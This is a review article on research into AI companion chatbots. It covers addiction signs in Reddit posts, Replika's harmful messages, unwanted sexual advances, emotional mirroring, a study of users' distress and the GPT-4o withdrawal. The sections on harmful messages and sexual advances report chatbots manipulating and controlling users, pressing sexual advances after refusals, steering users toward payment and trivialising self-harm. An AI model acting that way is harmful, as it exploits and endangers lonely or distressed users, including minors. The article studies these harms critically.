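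### Signs of addiction in companion forums

For *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit forums, up to October 2025. About 62% came from r/replika, 28% from r/CharacterAI and less than 2% from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. The researchers kept r/CharacterAI posts only if they had a score above 25.

The researchers used the language model Llama 3.3 to find exchanges in which a person expressed a need and the AI responded to it. They found 8,207 of these "interactions", so at least 96% of the posts contained none. The model then labelled the AI's role in each one, and the researchers grouped the labels into ten roles. Friend was the most common (36%), followed by romantic partner (31%) and coach (13%). Soulmate, which they treated as a separate role, made up less than 2%.

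These roles describe single exchanges, not whole relationships. In an example from the researchers' instructions to the model, a companion called Riku gives a user hugs and goodnight kisses, but one day advises them to share their news with real people. Riku's role is boyfriend in the first exchange and mentor in the second. The results for romantic partners therefore cover romantic exchanges and can leave out the rest of the relationship.

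To look for addiction, the team used a model by the psychologist Mark Griffiths, which has six signs:

- salience: the activity dominates someone's thoughts
- mood modification: they use it to change how they feel
- tolerance: they need more and more of it
- withdrawal: they feel bad without it
- conflict: it damages their relationships, work or goals
- relapse: they quit and then go back

Llama labelled each interaction with the signs it inferred. For romantic partners, the labels included mood modification in 38% of interactions, salience in 29% and "attachment" in 15%. Conflict was more typical of coaches (25%), guardians (19%) and friends (17%).

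Mood modification was the most common sign for every role, which is unsurprising given how the researchers chose the interactions. People often feel better when they express a need and a companion responds. They also use music, friends and spouses to feel better, so mood modification is weak evidence of dependence unless other signs accompany it.

The threshold for the other signs was also low. One poster had sent an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and wrote, "now I'm blushing and squirming and completely distracted at work". Agarwal and colleagues present this as an example of mood modification, salience and, because the AI distracted the poster from work, harm, though a flirtatious text from a human boyfriend could have the same effect.

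The 15% figure for "attachment" is also misleading, because the researchers' definition of this sign doesn't match their example. Their instructions define it as needing more and more interaction to get the same effect, which is tolerance, but their example is someone who became attached to a bot and talked to him every day. The figure could therefore include both people whose use was escalating and people who were just fond of a companion.

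The high rate of conflict for coaches may partly reflect the problems that lead people to seek coaching. Someone who asks an AI for help with procrastination or a failing relationship already has some disruption in their life, and the model may have misclassified it as caused by the chatbot. Agarwal and colleagues suggest stricter rules for high-risk roles and give romantic companions as their example, although their results link disruption more closely to coaches.

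Agarwal and colleagues also extracted similar numbers of statements of harm (10,852) and benefit (11,245), whereas on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI reports of benefit far outnumbered reports of harm. But they told the model to look for implicit as well as explicit risks and benefits, and one exchange could supply both. AI romantic partners were often a source of companionship and intimacy, but also of emotional disruption and violated boundaries. The paper classes each theme only as frequent or occasional for a role, so it doesn't show how many people with AI partners reported it.

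Human annotators checked the model's labels for signs of addiction in 40 interactions, and the labels were 80% accurate. With a sample that small, the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 68% and 92%.

### Teenagers who tried to stop

Posts in which people describe their own struggle to quit are better evidence of dependence, because a model doesn't have to infer the problem. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025) studied 318 such posts on r/CharacterAI, written between January 2023 and April 2025. They searched for words such as "addict", "obsess", "quit" and "unhealthy", used a language model to pick out writers aged 13 to 17, and then removed irrelevant posts by hand. The posts came from 291 accounts, most of which contributed only one.

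The researchers applied the same six signs, each covering one or more kinds of report. The table gives the most common kind for each sign.

| Sign | Most common report | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Frustration at being unable to stop | 60 | 18.9% |
| Salience | Strong attachment to bots | 43 | 13.5% |
| Withdrawal | Distress or anger over updates | 22 | 6.9% |
| Relapse | Quitting and then returning | 15 | 4.7% |
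| Tolerance | Use that began casually and grew | 13 | 4.1% |
| Mood modification | Using the app to feel better | 13 | 4.1% |

Mood modification, the most common sign in *Frictionless Love*, is among the least common here. The two teams used the same model of addiction but selected different material. A search for "addict" and "quit" finds people who are worried about their habits, while a search for needs that an AI met finds people who felt comforted, so neither ranking shows which signs are most common among users in general.

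The two studies are also less independent than they seem. All six examples of addiction that Agarwal and colleagues gave their model match quotations in the study of teenagers almost word for word. A quotation that Agarwal and colleagues attribute to r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, about feeling anxious when offline and missing an AI boyfriend, does too. Namvarpour and colleagues had paraphrased every quotation to protect the teenagers, so someone on another forum is unlikely to have written the same sentence independently.

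One of the teenagers skipped classes to use Character.AI, and another reported 89 hours of screen time in a week. In 40 posts (12.6%), teenagers described putting the app ahead of schoolwork, friends or looking after themselves, and in 24 (7.6%) they described losing relationships or becoming more isolated. Only 22 posts (6.9%) were in the category that included romantic bonds, although one of these teenagers had considered a character their girlfriend for months and thought about her all day.

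Teenagers asked for advice on quitting in 36 posts. Those who relapsed often described deleting the app in a moment of resolve and reinstalling it when they felt low. Others cut down or stopped, and in 18 posts they credited new friends, a relationship or other changes offline. One teenager saw no reason to role-play with a bot after finding a boyfriend. In another 17 posts, they blamed Character.AI's filters, and one user quit when the app began to block hugs.

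These posts show that some teenagers lost control of their use and knew it, but not how common the problem is, since the researchers searched for it on a forum with over 2.5 million members. The posts probably also make quitting look harder than it is, because a teenager who deletes the app and loses interest has little reason to return to r/CharacterAI and say so. Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, after the last of these posts.

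In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, members of the same team, later analysed a much larger collection of 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers. Users described comfort and a chance to rehearse relationships, but also dependence and disruption at school. They felt guilt, obligation or grief even when they knew the AI was artificial. Telling teenagers that a companion isn't real is therefore unlikely to be enough to help them leave it.

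### Harmful messages in shared chats

Screenshots show what a chatbot wrote, which a user's summary may leave out or distort. For *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 users had shared on r/replika between March 2017 and March 2023. Two researchers coded 2,000 excerpts by hand and developed a list of 13 harmful behaviours in six groups. GPT-4o then coded the rest.

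The published percentages are shares of the harmful cases. The table recalculates them as shares of all excerpts.

| Replika's behaviour | Excerpts | Share of all excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 3,539 | 10.0% |
| Breaking the rules of a relationship | 2,676 | 7.6% |
| False or misleading information | 1,931 | 5.5% |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 972 | 2.7% |
| Encouraging substance abuse or self-harm | 772 | 2.2% |
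| Violating privacy, or seeming to | 424 | 1.2% |

In total, the researchers classed 10,371 excerpts (29.3%) as harmful. This is probably too high, because the human coders found harm in 454 of their 2,000 excerpts (22.7%), a rate that would give a total of about 8,000. Neither percentage measures how many of Replika's messages are harmful overall, because users post the chats they find funny, touching or shocking.

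Sexual misconduct was the largest part of the first group, with 1,678 excerpts. The second group, which matters most for romance, includes 1,358 cases in which Replika disregarded a user's feelings, 639 of control, 365 of manipulation and 314 of infidelity. When one parent said their daughter had been bullied, Replika replied that it was Monday and time to go back to work. Another user wrote, "My Replika cheated on me and she liked it".

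Context could change the meaning of many of these excerpts. Zhang and colleagues counted potential harm even when the user had not objected. Their examples of control include a Replika that advised a user to leave work early "because you want to spend more time with me". For a lonely user, this might be pressure to withdraw from ordinary life, but a user who wanted a partner with a mind of her own might enjoy it as flirtation.

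Users also provoked some of the behaviour. In a popular challenge on r/replika, they gave their companions imaginary guns or knives to see what would happen. To separate such cases, the researchers identified four roles that an AI can play in harm, depending on who starts it and how directly the AI takes part:

| | AI takes part directly | AI encourages or allows it |
|---|---|---|
| AI starts it | Perpetrator | Instigator |
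| User starts it | Facilitator | Enabler |

The paper classes Replika as a perpetrator when it insults a user unprovoked, and as a facilitator when it joins in as a user role-plays taking drugs. The distinction helps in deciding what to fix, because a company might prevent insults by changing the model's training, but would need to detect a user's distress to stop the chatbot from enabling self-harm. The paper doesn't report how often Replika played each role, so readers can't tell how much of the harm began with users.

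The researchers found 304 excerpts, under 1% of the collection, in which Replika's messages encouraged, trivialised or acted out self-harm or suicide. When one user said they planned to die the next day, Replika responded with generic encouragement. A chatbot that people turn to in distress should not fail in these ways, even rarely.

### Unwanted sexual advances

App reviews include the views of people who may never join a companion forum, including those who quit the app within minutes. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, started with 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika on the Google Play Store, written between September 2017 and October 2023. They removed very short and long reviews and kept the 35,105 with negative sentiment. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints about sexual harassment. The researchers read all 1,040 and rejected 240,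 which left 800.

These 800 complaints are 2.3% of the negative reviews and 0.5% of all the reviews collected. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers checked only the reviews the model flagged, not the roughly 34,000 it did not flag. They also removed long reviews, which may have included some of the most detailed accounts. Even a full count would not show how many users received unwanted advances, since most people never review an app.

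About 40% of the complaints were too vague to classify further. In 177 (22.1%), users said the chatbot persisted after they objected, sometimes after several refusals. Another 106 (13.2%) concerned photos that it sent or requested, and 93 (11.6%) described advances that led to a request for money. For example, some users received a blurred sexual image and then an offer to subscribe. In 21 reviews, users said they were minors.

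Many of these people did not want a romance. Some had set Replika to act as a friend or a brother and found that it flirted anyway. Users who had paid for the romantic mode also complained, including one who said the companion assaulted them in role-play. In 85 complaints (10.6%), users said that tools meant to let them refuse, such as downvotes, stop commands and relationship settings, had failed.

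Complaints about unwanted advances rose in late 2022, after Luka let Replika's avatars send erotic selfies. They peaked at 2.97% of a month's reviews. The paper dates this peak to December 2023, but its data end two months earlier, and the events on its timeline suggest the peak was in December 2022. Complaints fell sharply after Luka restricted sexual content in February 2023. Press coverage could have prompted some of the reviews, but the timing suggests that the company's decisions affected how often users received unwanted advances.

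The filter therefore protected some Replika users from harassment, though it took a sexual partner away from others. Luka could have served both groups better by making Replika follow each user's chosen relationship setting and stop when told to.

### Emotional mirroring

A chatbot may also encourage attachment in ways that users wouldn't complain about. *Illusions of Intimacy* examined 216,345 turns of conversation from screenshots that users posted on AI companion forums in 2022 and 2023. A program scored each turn for emotions such as joy, sadness, anger and love. The emotions expressed in the chatbots' messages tended to follow those in the users' messages from one turn to the next. The researchers call this mirroring and compare it with the way people form bonds.

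According to a Stanford University summary of *Illusions of Intimacy*, chatbots expressed more love and optimism than users did, and less anger and disgust. They also went along with 60% to 70% of users' sexual and violent messages. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two kinds of message. A chatbot that plays along with an adult's erotic scene may be doing what the user wants, but playing along with threats may make them seem normal.

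The screenshots support the finding that chatbots respond warmly and in tune with the user. They are weaker evidence that mirroring users' emotions causes attachment, because the typical excerpt had only five turns and users chose which ones to post. To test this, researchers would need to vary how closely a chatbot mirrors users and track how attached they become.

The same study compared forums by their shared members and found that AI companion forums were close to communities associated with coping through avoidance and withdrawal. The Stanford summary also links them to addiction-related behaviour, but the paper itself found no strong or consistent pattern for addiction. The comparison is between forums, so it can't show that any particular member has an addiction.

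### The dispute over addiction and attachment

Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots for the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. According to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, they accept that these bonds can matter deeply, but conclude that the studies establish neither true attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction. They argue that researchers use both terms too loosely and often group very different technologies together.

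In psychology, an attachment bond has four functions: a person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them for comfort in distress, relies on them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated from them. People posting on forums often describe comfort and separation distress, but they write less about whether an AI partner makes them more confident elsewhere in their lives. None of the studies of posts described above tested for all four functions. Agarwal and colleagues used "attachment" to mean tolerance, while the teenage study used it to mean a strong emotional bond.

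Problematic use involves losing control, letting the activity crowd out other parts of life, or continuing despite real harm. Frequent or comforting use is not enough, so much of the mood modification in *Frictionless Love* would not qualify. A teenager who skips classes to use Character.AI, deletes the app and keeps reinstalling it fits the description much better.

The review's original search records were lost, so the team had to reconstruct its set of studies, which is not exhaustive. The review covered work from 2010 to 2025, so it could not assess *Frictionless Love*. Its conclusion concerns what researchers have demonstrated and does not rule out that some users are addicted.

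Other researchers are more willing to use the word "addiction". *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* distinguishes addiction to escapist role-play, to pseudosocial companions and to "epistemic rabbit holes". Differences in what helped people quit offer some support for separating the types. According to PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*, drawing or writing fan fiction worked well for people with the role-play type, whereas deleting the app had mixed results for all three. Still, these could be distinct patterns of excessive use without any of them being a clinical addiction.

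The disagreement is clearest over withdrawal. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a 2026 review, likens users' grief and anger after Replika removed erotic role-play to withdrawal, though it allows that the condition may not be clinically diagnosable. But people also feel grief and anger when a human partner leaves. If the distress were mainly withdrawal from a habit, a similar chatbot should relieve it. One teenager who tried other apps still missed a particular character, which looks more like losing someone than craving an activity. That is only one account, but researchers could study whether switching to a similar chatbot relieves other users' distress.

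People use the word "addicted" freely, so a clinical assessment would help. Someone who chats with an AI boyfriend for an hour each evening and sleeps well might write that they are addicted, and so might someone who has failed a course and tried to quit four times. The 9.5% of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI posts that Claude labelled as showing emotional dependence could include posts from both. A clinician would ask each person how long the problem had lasted, what harm it had done, whether they could stop, and whether depression or another condition explained it better.

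*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a 2026 review of research on problematic AI use, points out that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots. Some researchers instead adapt criteria for other behavioural addictions. One questionnaire, described in PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use*, includes a question about whether people have tried and failed to cut back. Even without an agreed diagnosis, researchers who ask everyone the same questions can distinguish people who don't have a problem from those who have one but haven't posted about it, which they can't do by reading posts alone.

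A survey can also find dependence among people who are happy with their companions. In *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) describe a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly also tended to report more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. But that survey recruited from companion groups on social media, so, like the studies of posts, it missed people who never join such groups.

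## Changes in Replika users' language after they joined its forums

People who write that they can't stop talking to a chatbot may have been lonely long before they downloaded it, so *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared what Replika users wrote on Reddit in the year before they joined a Replika forum with what they wrote in the year after. Their posts that read as lonely or suicidal increased relative to those of similar people on Reddit. The study is the main attempt to infer cause and effect from forum posts, and its design is much stronger than a count of complaints. But the loneliness result comes almost entirely from a fall in lonely posts in the comparison group, and the same figures could have arisen without Replika harming anyone.

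### The people in the study

The researchers began with 47,923 posts that 10,643 people wrote on r/replika between January 2023 and February 2025. Among the most common short phrases in these posts, the ones showing active use all contained "my Replika" or "my Rep". About a third of the posters, 3,451 people, had used such a phrase. For each of them, the researchers defined the "treatment date" as the day the person first posted or commented in any of seven Replika forums. They then downloaded the person's Reddit history for the year before and the year after that date.

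The researchers built three comparison groups: people who used general-purpose chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini), people who used voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, and 10,055 people who had posted nothing about AI assistants. People in the third group had no joining date, so the researchers gave them placebo dates with the same distribution over time as the real ones.

### Matching and difference-in-differences

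Replika users differ from other Reddit users before they join a Replika forum, so a direct comparison would confuse the effect of Replika with these existing differences. Propensity score matching reduces this problem. A propensity score is the estimated probability that someone with given traits belongs to the Replika group. Researchers sort people into strata with similar scores and compare Replika users with other people only within each stratum.

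Suppose there are 100 Replika users and 1,000 other people. One stratum, heavy posters who often write about being alone, contains 60 Replika users and 40 of the others. In that stratum, 12% of Replika users' posts express loneliness, against 10% for the others. In the other stratum, the figures are 3% and 2%. Without matching, Replika users seem far lonelier, at 8.4% against 2.3%. Within the strata, the gaps are two points and one point, which average 1.6 when weighted by the number of Replika users. The rest of the original gap arises because a larger share of Replika users are heavy posters who often write about being alone.

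Yuan and colleagues matched Replika users with people elsewhere on Reddit on how much they posted, their use of the 500 most common words and of psychological categories of words, and how often their earlier posts showed loneliness, depression, anxiety, stress or suicidal thinking. After matching, 1,984 of the 3,451 Replika users remained. The others presumably had no close counterparts, so the results may leave out the most unusual users, who could be the most attached.

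Difference-in-differences then compares changes over time. If lonely posts rise from 6% to 7% among Replika users and fall from 6% to 5% among their matches, the estimate is:

(7 − 6) − (5 − 6) = 2 percentage points

Half of that estimate comes from people who never joined a Replika forum. Treating the estimate as an effect of Replika requires the parallel trends assumption, that Replika users' scores would have changed in the same way as their matches' scores if they had not joined. The researchers plotted each group's scores for the year before the users joined and saw no systematic divergence.

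### Scoring distress from words

In the Reddit part of the study, the researchers used classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples which words and phrases distinguish one kind of text from another. They measured the share of each person's posts and comments that each classifier flagged. No one in this part of the study answered questions about how they felt.

The classifiers for depression, anxiety, stress and suicidal ideation came from *A Social Media Study on the Effects of Psychiatric Medication Use* (Saha, Sugar and colleagues, 2019), which applied them to people's tweets. They were trained to distinguish posts on support forums, such as r/depression and r/SuicideWatch, from posts on other forums. According to the study's slides, there were 20 of these other forums, including r/movies and r/aww, which is mostly cute animals. The classifiers were right about 90%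 of the time on test posts, but telling a post on a depression forum from one about a film is much easier than telling a depressed person from someone who is having a bad week or discussing depression.

The loneliness classifier could easily label a post as lonely when its writer is thanking their Replika for making them less lonely. Yuan and colleagues trained it on about 6,000 posts that Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) had labelled in *Many Ways to Be Lonely*. The lonely examples included posts from people giving advice who said they had been lonely and now felt better. The other examples came from forums for students and young adults, and Jiang and colleagues had picked them partly because they lacked words such as "alone" and "lonely".

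The researchers measured grief differently. They took a list of 2,357 phrases typical of grief forums and averaged how pleasant and how intense the matching words in each person's posts were. The study found a higher score for pleasantness, which means that the grief-related words were less negative in tone. The abstract reports "greater grief expression", but these averages don't measure how much someone writes about grief.

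There are still reasons to take language seriously as evidence. *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) notes that other researchers have found cues in people's tweets that correlate with clinical assessments of depression. It also cites a review of more than 200 studies that identified selection bias and the lack of data over time as the main threats to this kind of research. Following the same people for two years deals with the lack of data over time. Yuan and colleagues caution that their scores are not diagnoses and shouldn't be applied to individuals.

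### Two estimates that sometimes disagree

The detailed results compare Replika users with people who used other AI assistants and with people who didn't post about AI, so they don't establish whether Replika users changed differently from ChatGPT users in particular. Each comparison has two estimates. The average treatment effect (ATE) compares how much scores changed within strata and gives the gap as a percentage. The difference-in-differences (DiD) estimate comes from a regression on daily scores and appears to be in percentage points for the distress measures. An asterisk marks results that chance could easily explain.

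| Measure | ATE, other AI | DiD, other AI | ATE, no AI | DiD, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +105.9% | +0.58 | +63.3% | +0.44 |
| Suicidal ideation | +28.3% | +0.95 | +37.7% | +0.61 |
| Depression | −4.8%* | +1.83 | +15.0% | +1.67 |
| Stress | −1.3%* | +1.35 | +9.6% | +2.12 |
| Anxiety | −20.3% | +0.28* | +9.6%* | +0.54 |
| Grief: pleasantness | +15.8% | +7.58 | +6.5% | −2.54* |
| Grief: intensity | +17.7% | +6.02 | +7.7% | −2.91* |
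| Interpersonal focus | +13.5% | +0.74 | +12.9% | +0.76 |

Loneliness, suicidal ideation and interpersonal focus rose on both estimates and relative to both comparison groups. These are the study's firmest results, though the effects are small. The 106% effect on loneliness corresponds to a Cohen's d of 0.19, which is the gap between two groups divided by the spread among individuals. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small. If the regression figure of 0.58 is in percentage points, it means about one extra lonely post or comment in every 170.

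The results for the other forms of distress are less clear. Relative to users of other AI assistants, Replika users' depression fell slightly on one estimate and rose on the other. Their anxiety fell by a fifth on the first and didn't change reliably on the second. The estimates can conflict because one method compares proportional changes and the other compares absolute changes. For example, if one group's depressed posts rise from 10% to 10.8% and another's from 2% to 2.4%, the second group has the larger proportional rise (20% against 8%) but the smaller absolute one (0.4 percentage points against 0.8). Matching should keep the groups' starting levels closer than that, so the conflict may have other causes. Whether Replika users became more depressed than users of other AI depends on which estimate one prefers.

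Yuan and colleagues also count better readability among the benefits. They measured it with the Coleman–Liau index, which rises as words and sentences get longer. They describe a lower score as meaning simpler text, yet they interpret a higher score among Replika users as greater clarity and a possible sign of emotional recovery. The result held only in comparison with users of other AI, and it suggests that Replika users' writing became slightly harder to read.

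### Why the comparison groups matter so much

The table below shows how much each group's score changed. Judging by the arithmetic, the changes appear to be proportions, so 0.12 is a rise of 12%.

| Measure | Replika users | Other AI | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.03 | −0.47 | −0.30 |
| Suicidal ideation | +0.12 | −0.10 | −0.17 |
| Depression | +0.08 | +0.18 | −0.04 |
| Stress | +0.08 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
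| Anxiety | +0.02 | +0.33 | −0.06 |

Replika users' loneliness hardly changed. The reported doubling arises because loneliness fell by nearly half among similar people who used other AI assistants. This could still be an effect of Replika. Perhaps lonely people tend to recover over a year and having a companion prevents that, which would be a serious harm, though a different one from making people lonelier.

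The fall could also come from the matching. To find counterparts for Replika users, the researchers needed people in the other groups who had written unusually many lonely posts in the year before. Some of those people are always lonely. Others were having a bad year, perhaps after a divorce, and would soon write fewer lonely posts. The matched group's average score would then fall whatever Replika users did, a pattern called regression to the mean. *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) warns that matching on earlier outcomes can create bias in this way. *Causal Inference under Dynamic Selection and Latent Heterogeneity* (2026) explains that when people join something partly because of their recent circumstances, those who joined and those who didn't can look alike in the previous year and still have different long-run levels.

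Statisticians disagree about whether such matching is a mistake. *Matching ≤ Hybrid ≤ Difference in Differences* (2024) reports that studies of job training came close to the results of real experiments when they matched people on past earnings, but it describes the general question as still open. *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis* (2022) shows mathematically that matching can correct for hidden differences between people but can also introduce bias. So it isn't certain that regression to the mean explains the loneliness result, but it would produce the same pattern of a flat line for Replika users and a steep fall for everyone else.

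The plots of earlier trends don't show whether Replika caused the gap, because the matching itself makes the groups similar in the year before users joined a Replika forum. A better check would be to match people on the first six months of that year and then follow them for the next six, when nobody had yet joined. If the comparison users' loneliness fell in those months too, Replika couldn't be the reason for the gap.

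The result for suicidal ideation is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend only on a fall in the comparison group's score. Replika users' own score rose by about 12%, though it is unclear whether the companion caused the rise.

### What happens on the treatment date

The date that Yuan and colleagues describe as a user's first self-disclosed interaction with a companion is the day the user first posted or commented in a Replika forum. People may use the app for months or years before then. In one post the researchers paraphrase, a user looks back on a year with a companion called Angel. If that had been the user's first post, the whole relationship so far would fall in the "before" period, and the study would measure what happened after they found the forum.

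People probably also join at particular moments. Economists call a version of this problem Ashenfelter's dip, after the finding that people's earnings often fall shortly before they enter job training. Many would have recovered anyway, so the training looks more effective than it is. If people turn to Replika at a temporary low point, the same bias would make Replika look better than it is, and a finding of harm would be more convincing. But if they turn to it early in a long decline, such as the slow breakup of a marriage, the decline will continue after they join and look like an effect of Replika. A year-long survey, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, found some evidence that people use social chatbots more after they come to feel less connected. The matching can account for a decline that already shows in someone's posts, but not for a separation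 they haven't mentioned on Reddit.

Luka removed erotic role-play in February 2023, a month after the collected posts begin. De Freitas and colleagues counted 9,721 posts in Replika forums between the removal and the end of that month. They covered more forums than r/replika, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but as much as a fifth of the 47,923 posts used to identify Replika users may date from those few weeks. Some people probably joined to protest or grieve. For anyone who had joined during the previous year, the removal falls in the "after" period.

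Yuan and colleagues mention the removal in their discussion as an example of how a relationship with an AI can end, but don't consider whether it affected their results. The placebo dates don't rule this out, because people in the comparison groups lived through the same month without losing anything. Some of the rise in distress may therefore be due to Luka's removal of the feature rather than to having a companion. The researchers could test this by repeating the analysis with only the people who joined after Luka restored the feature in late March 2023.

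### More distress or more talk about it

Joining a forum also changes what people write about. For the Replika group, the treatment date was the day of each user's first post in a Replika forum, and Yuan and colleagues don't report removing posts in those forums from the "after" text. People who start writing about their Replika will use more words about relationships, which may fully explain the rise in interpersonal focus. They will also write more about loneliness, including loneliness they say they no longer feel.

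This problem could hide a benefit as well as exaggerate a harm. If posts of thanks in Replika forums were counted as lonely, Replika users' loneliness score may have stayed flat even though loneliness fell in the rest of their writing. Scoring only posts made outside the Replika forums, before and after users joined them, would show whether this happened.

Even on other forums, people may become more open without feeling worse. Someone who has spent months telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, or reading strangers' posts about theirs, may find it easier to mention such thoughts in public, which for some people would be an improvement. Other users may confide in Replika and no longer feel the need to tell Reddit. A classifier can't distinguish these cases because its only input is the text of the posts. Asking people directly avoids this problem. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao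 and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice and linked sustained use to lower well-being.

### The interviews

The researchers also interviewed 18 US adults who used AI companions to learn how a companion might affect someone's life. They recruited in Reddit and Facebook groups, received 573 responses to a screening form and rejected people whose answers about the apps didn't make sense. On a short loneliness questionnaire, participants typically said they lacked companionship or felt isolated at least some of the time.

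The researchers fitted the accounts to Mark Knapp's 1978 model of how human relationships develop. People usually began out of curiosity, because a friend used the app, or because nobody else was available. They then gave the companion a name or personality and relied on it more. Some eventually feared losing it. One man whose partner had died chose a celebrity character on Character.AI as his girlfriend because its positive outlook reminded him of her.

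Several participants thought the companion had helped them deal with other people. One kept running out of things to say to a friend, so he practised on a fictional character who resembled her. Another said they had learned from Replika to stop rushing into decisions. But the same person had stopped seeing the need for friends ("I feel like Replika is enough for me"). They described trying to put human contact first, failing, and ending up in bed chatting to the app. A chatbot advised a third participant, who had nobody to talk to, to look for more people.

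These accounts make it plausible that a companion could keep a lonely person lonely, which is the more interesting reading of the Reddit figures, but one person's story of withdrawal can't confirm it. The interviewees weren't the people whose posts the researchers had scored, and some used apps other than Replika. Yuan and colleagues use the interviews to explain the rise in lonely language, but their explanation is only as reliable as the evidence for that rise.

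Publicity for the study made stronger claims than the paper did. *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, a statement from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology, calls the study "one of the first causal, long-term examinations" of the subject. The paper says that an observational study can't establish true causality or rule out the effects of events in people's lives that they didn't mention on Reddit. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, also says in the statement that "over time, people stop reaching out". Nothing in the Reddit data shows this. After joining, Replika users posted more often than users of other AI assistants did, and about as often as people who didn't post about AI.

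### Romance within the Replika group

People who write "my Replika" may not be in a romantic relationship with it. The user who posted about Angel, for example, calls her an assistant, companion and close friend. According to De Freitas and colleagues, only about half of Replika's users are in a romance with it, and the share among these 1,984 people could be higher or lower. The published effects are averages over the whole group, so if romance made some people lonelier while friendship made others less lonely, the two effects could cancel out and produce a small average change like the one found for loneliness. The posts already contain much of the information needed to check this, since many users say whether they are writing about a friend, a girlfriend or a husband.

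## The withdrawal of GPT-4o and other losses of AI partners

Luka's 2023 filter was an early case of a company changing or ending its users' relationships with an AI. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model behind many people's ChatGPT partners, but returned it to paying users within a week. It permanently withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Researchers have since studied the protest, tested whether newer models really are colder, and compared 30 disruptions across the industry. On the affected forums, distress seems to rise slightly just after a disruption, and more when users can no longer continue the relationship as before. It is much less clear what would soften the loss.

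### From GPT-5's launch to the end of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). GPT-5 replaced it on August 7, 2025. According to the release notes quoted by the software blogger Willison (2025), users' GPT-4o conversations would now open in GPT-5. Someone who returned to a conversation with an AI partner that day therefore found the old messages still there but a new model replying.

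The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that subscribers to the Plus plan could keep GPT-4o. In the same statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), he said a fault in the system that chooses between models had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" on its first day. Some of the earliest complaints about GPT-5 may therefore have been caused by this fault. By August 13 every paying user had GPT-4o back, and Altman wrote that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever withdrew the model, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

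After OpenAI restored GPT-4o, users who selected it sometimes got replies from another model. In late September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. These were presumably the conversations that mattered most to people in a romance with GPT-4o.

OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that the final withdrawal of GPT-4o would take effect on February 13. The company explained that newer models now had more personality and adjustable warmth, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. OpenAI didn't say whether the percentage counted people on free accounts, who could not choose GPT-4o. If it did, the share among people who could choose it was higher.

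Old conversations moved to newer models by default, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Business and education customers kept GPT-4o inside their customised chatbots until April 3. Others could still use some versions through OpenAI's API, which lets outside software use its models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were already building their own versions of GPT-4o before the withdrawal.

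The campaign to save the model was still active eight months later, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). The article said OpenAI would remove the oldest API version of GPT-4o on October 23. Batista's *Fim de uma era* (2026) reports that OpenAI switched off old versions of GPT-4 and o1 on that date. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives January 14, 2027, as the end of GPT-4o in the API. If that date holds, home-made versions that rely on the API will stop working too.

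### What the protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written on X between August 6 and 14, 2025. Two researchers read all of them and distinguished reliance on GPT-4o as a tool from attachment to it as a companion. About 13% of posts expressed reliance, 27% attachment and 6% both. Some users had built their working habits around the model, including one who described it as a partner in a creative business. Others had lost a companion with a name, including one who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

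These percentages understate how common attachment was among posts that gave a substantive grievance, because 59% of the collection fitted none of the researchers' ten codes. Of the 611 posts that fitted at least one, two thirds expressed attachment. The posts came from only 381 accounts. Lai's category, like those in the other studies of the protest, includes friends and confidants as well as lovers, so none of the studies shows how many protesters had lost a romantic partner.

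Lai argues that taking away users' choice turned private grief into a campaign for rights. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights or consent (27.7% against 14.9%). They were more likely to use the language of grief and betrayal (19.3% against 13.4%), but chance could explain that difference.

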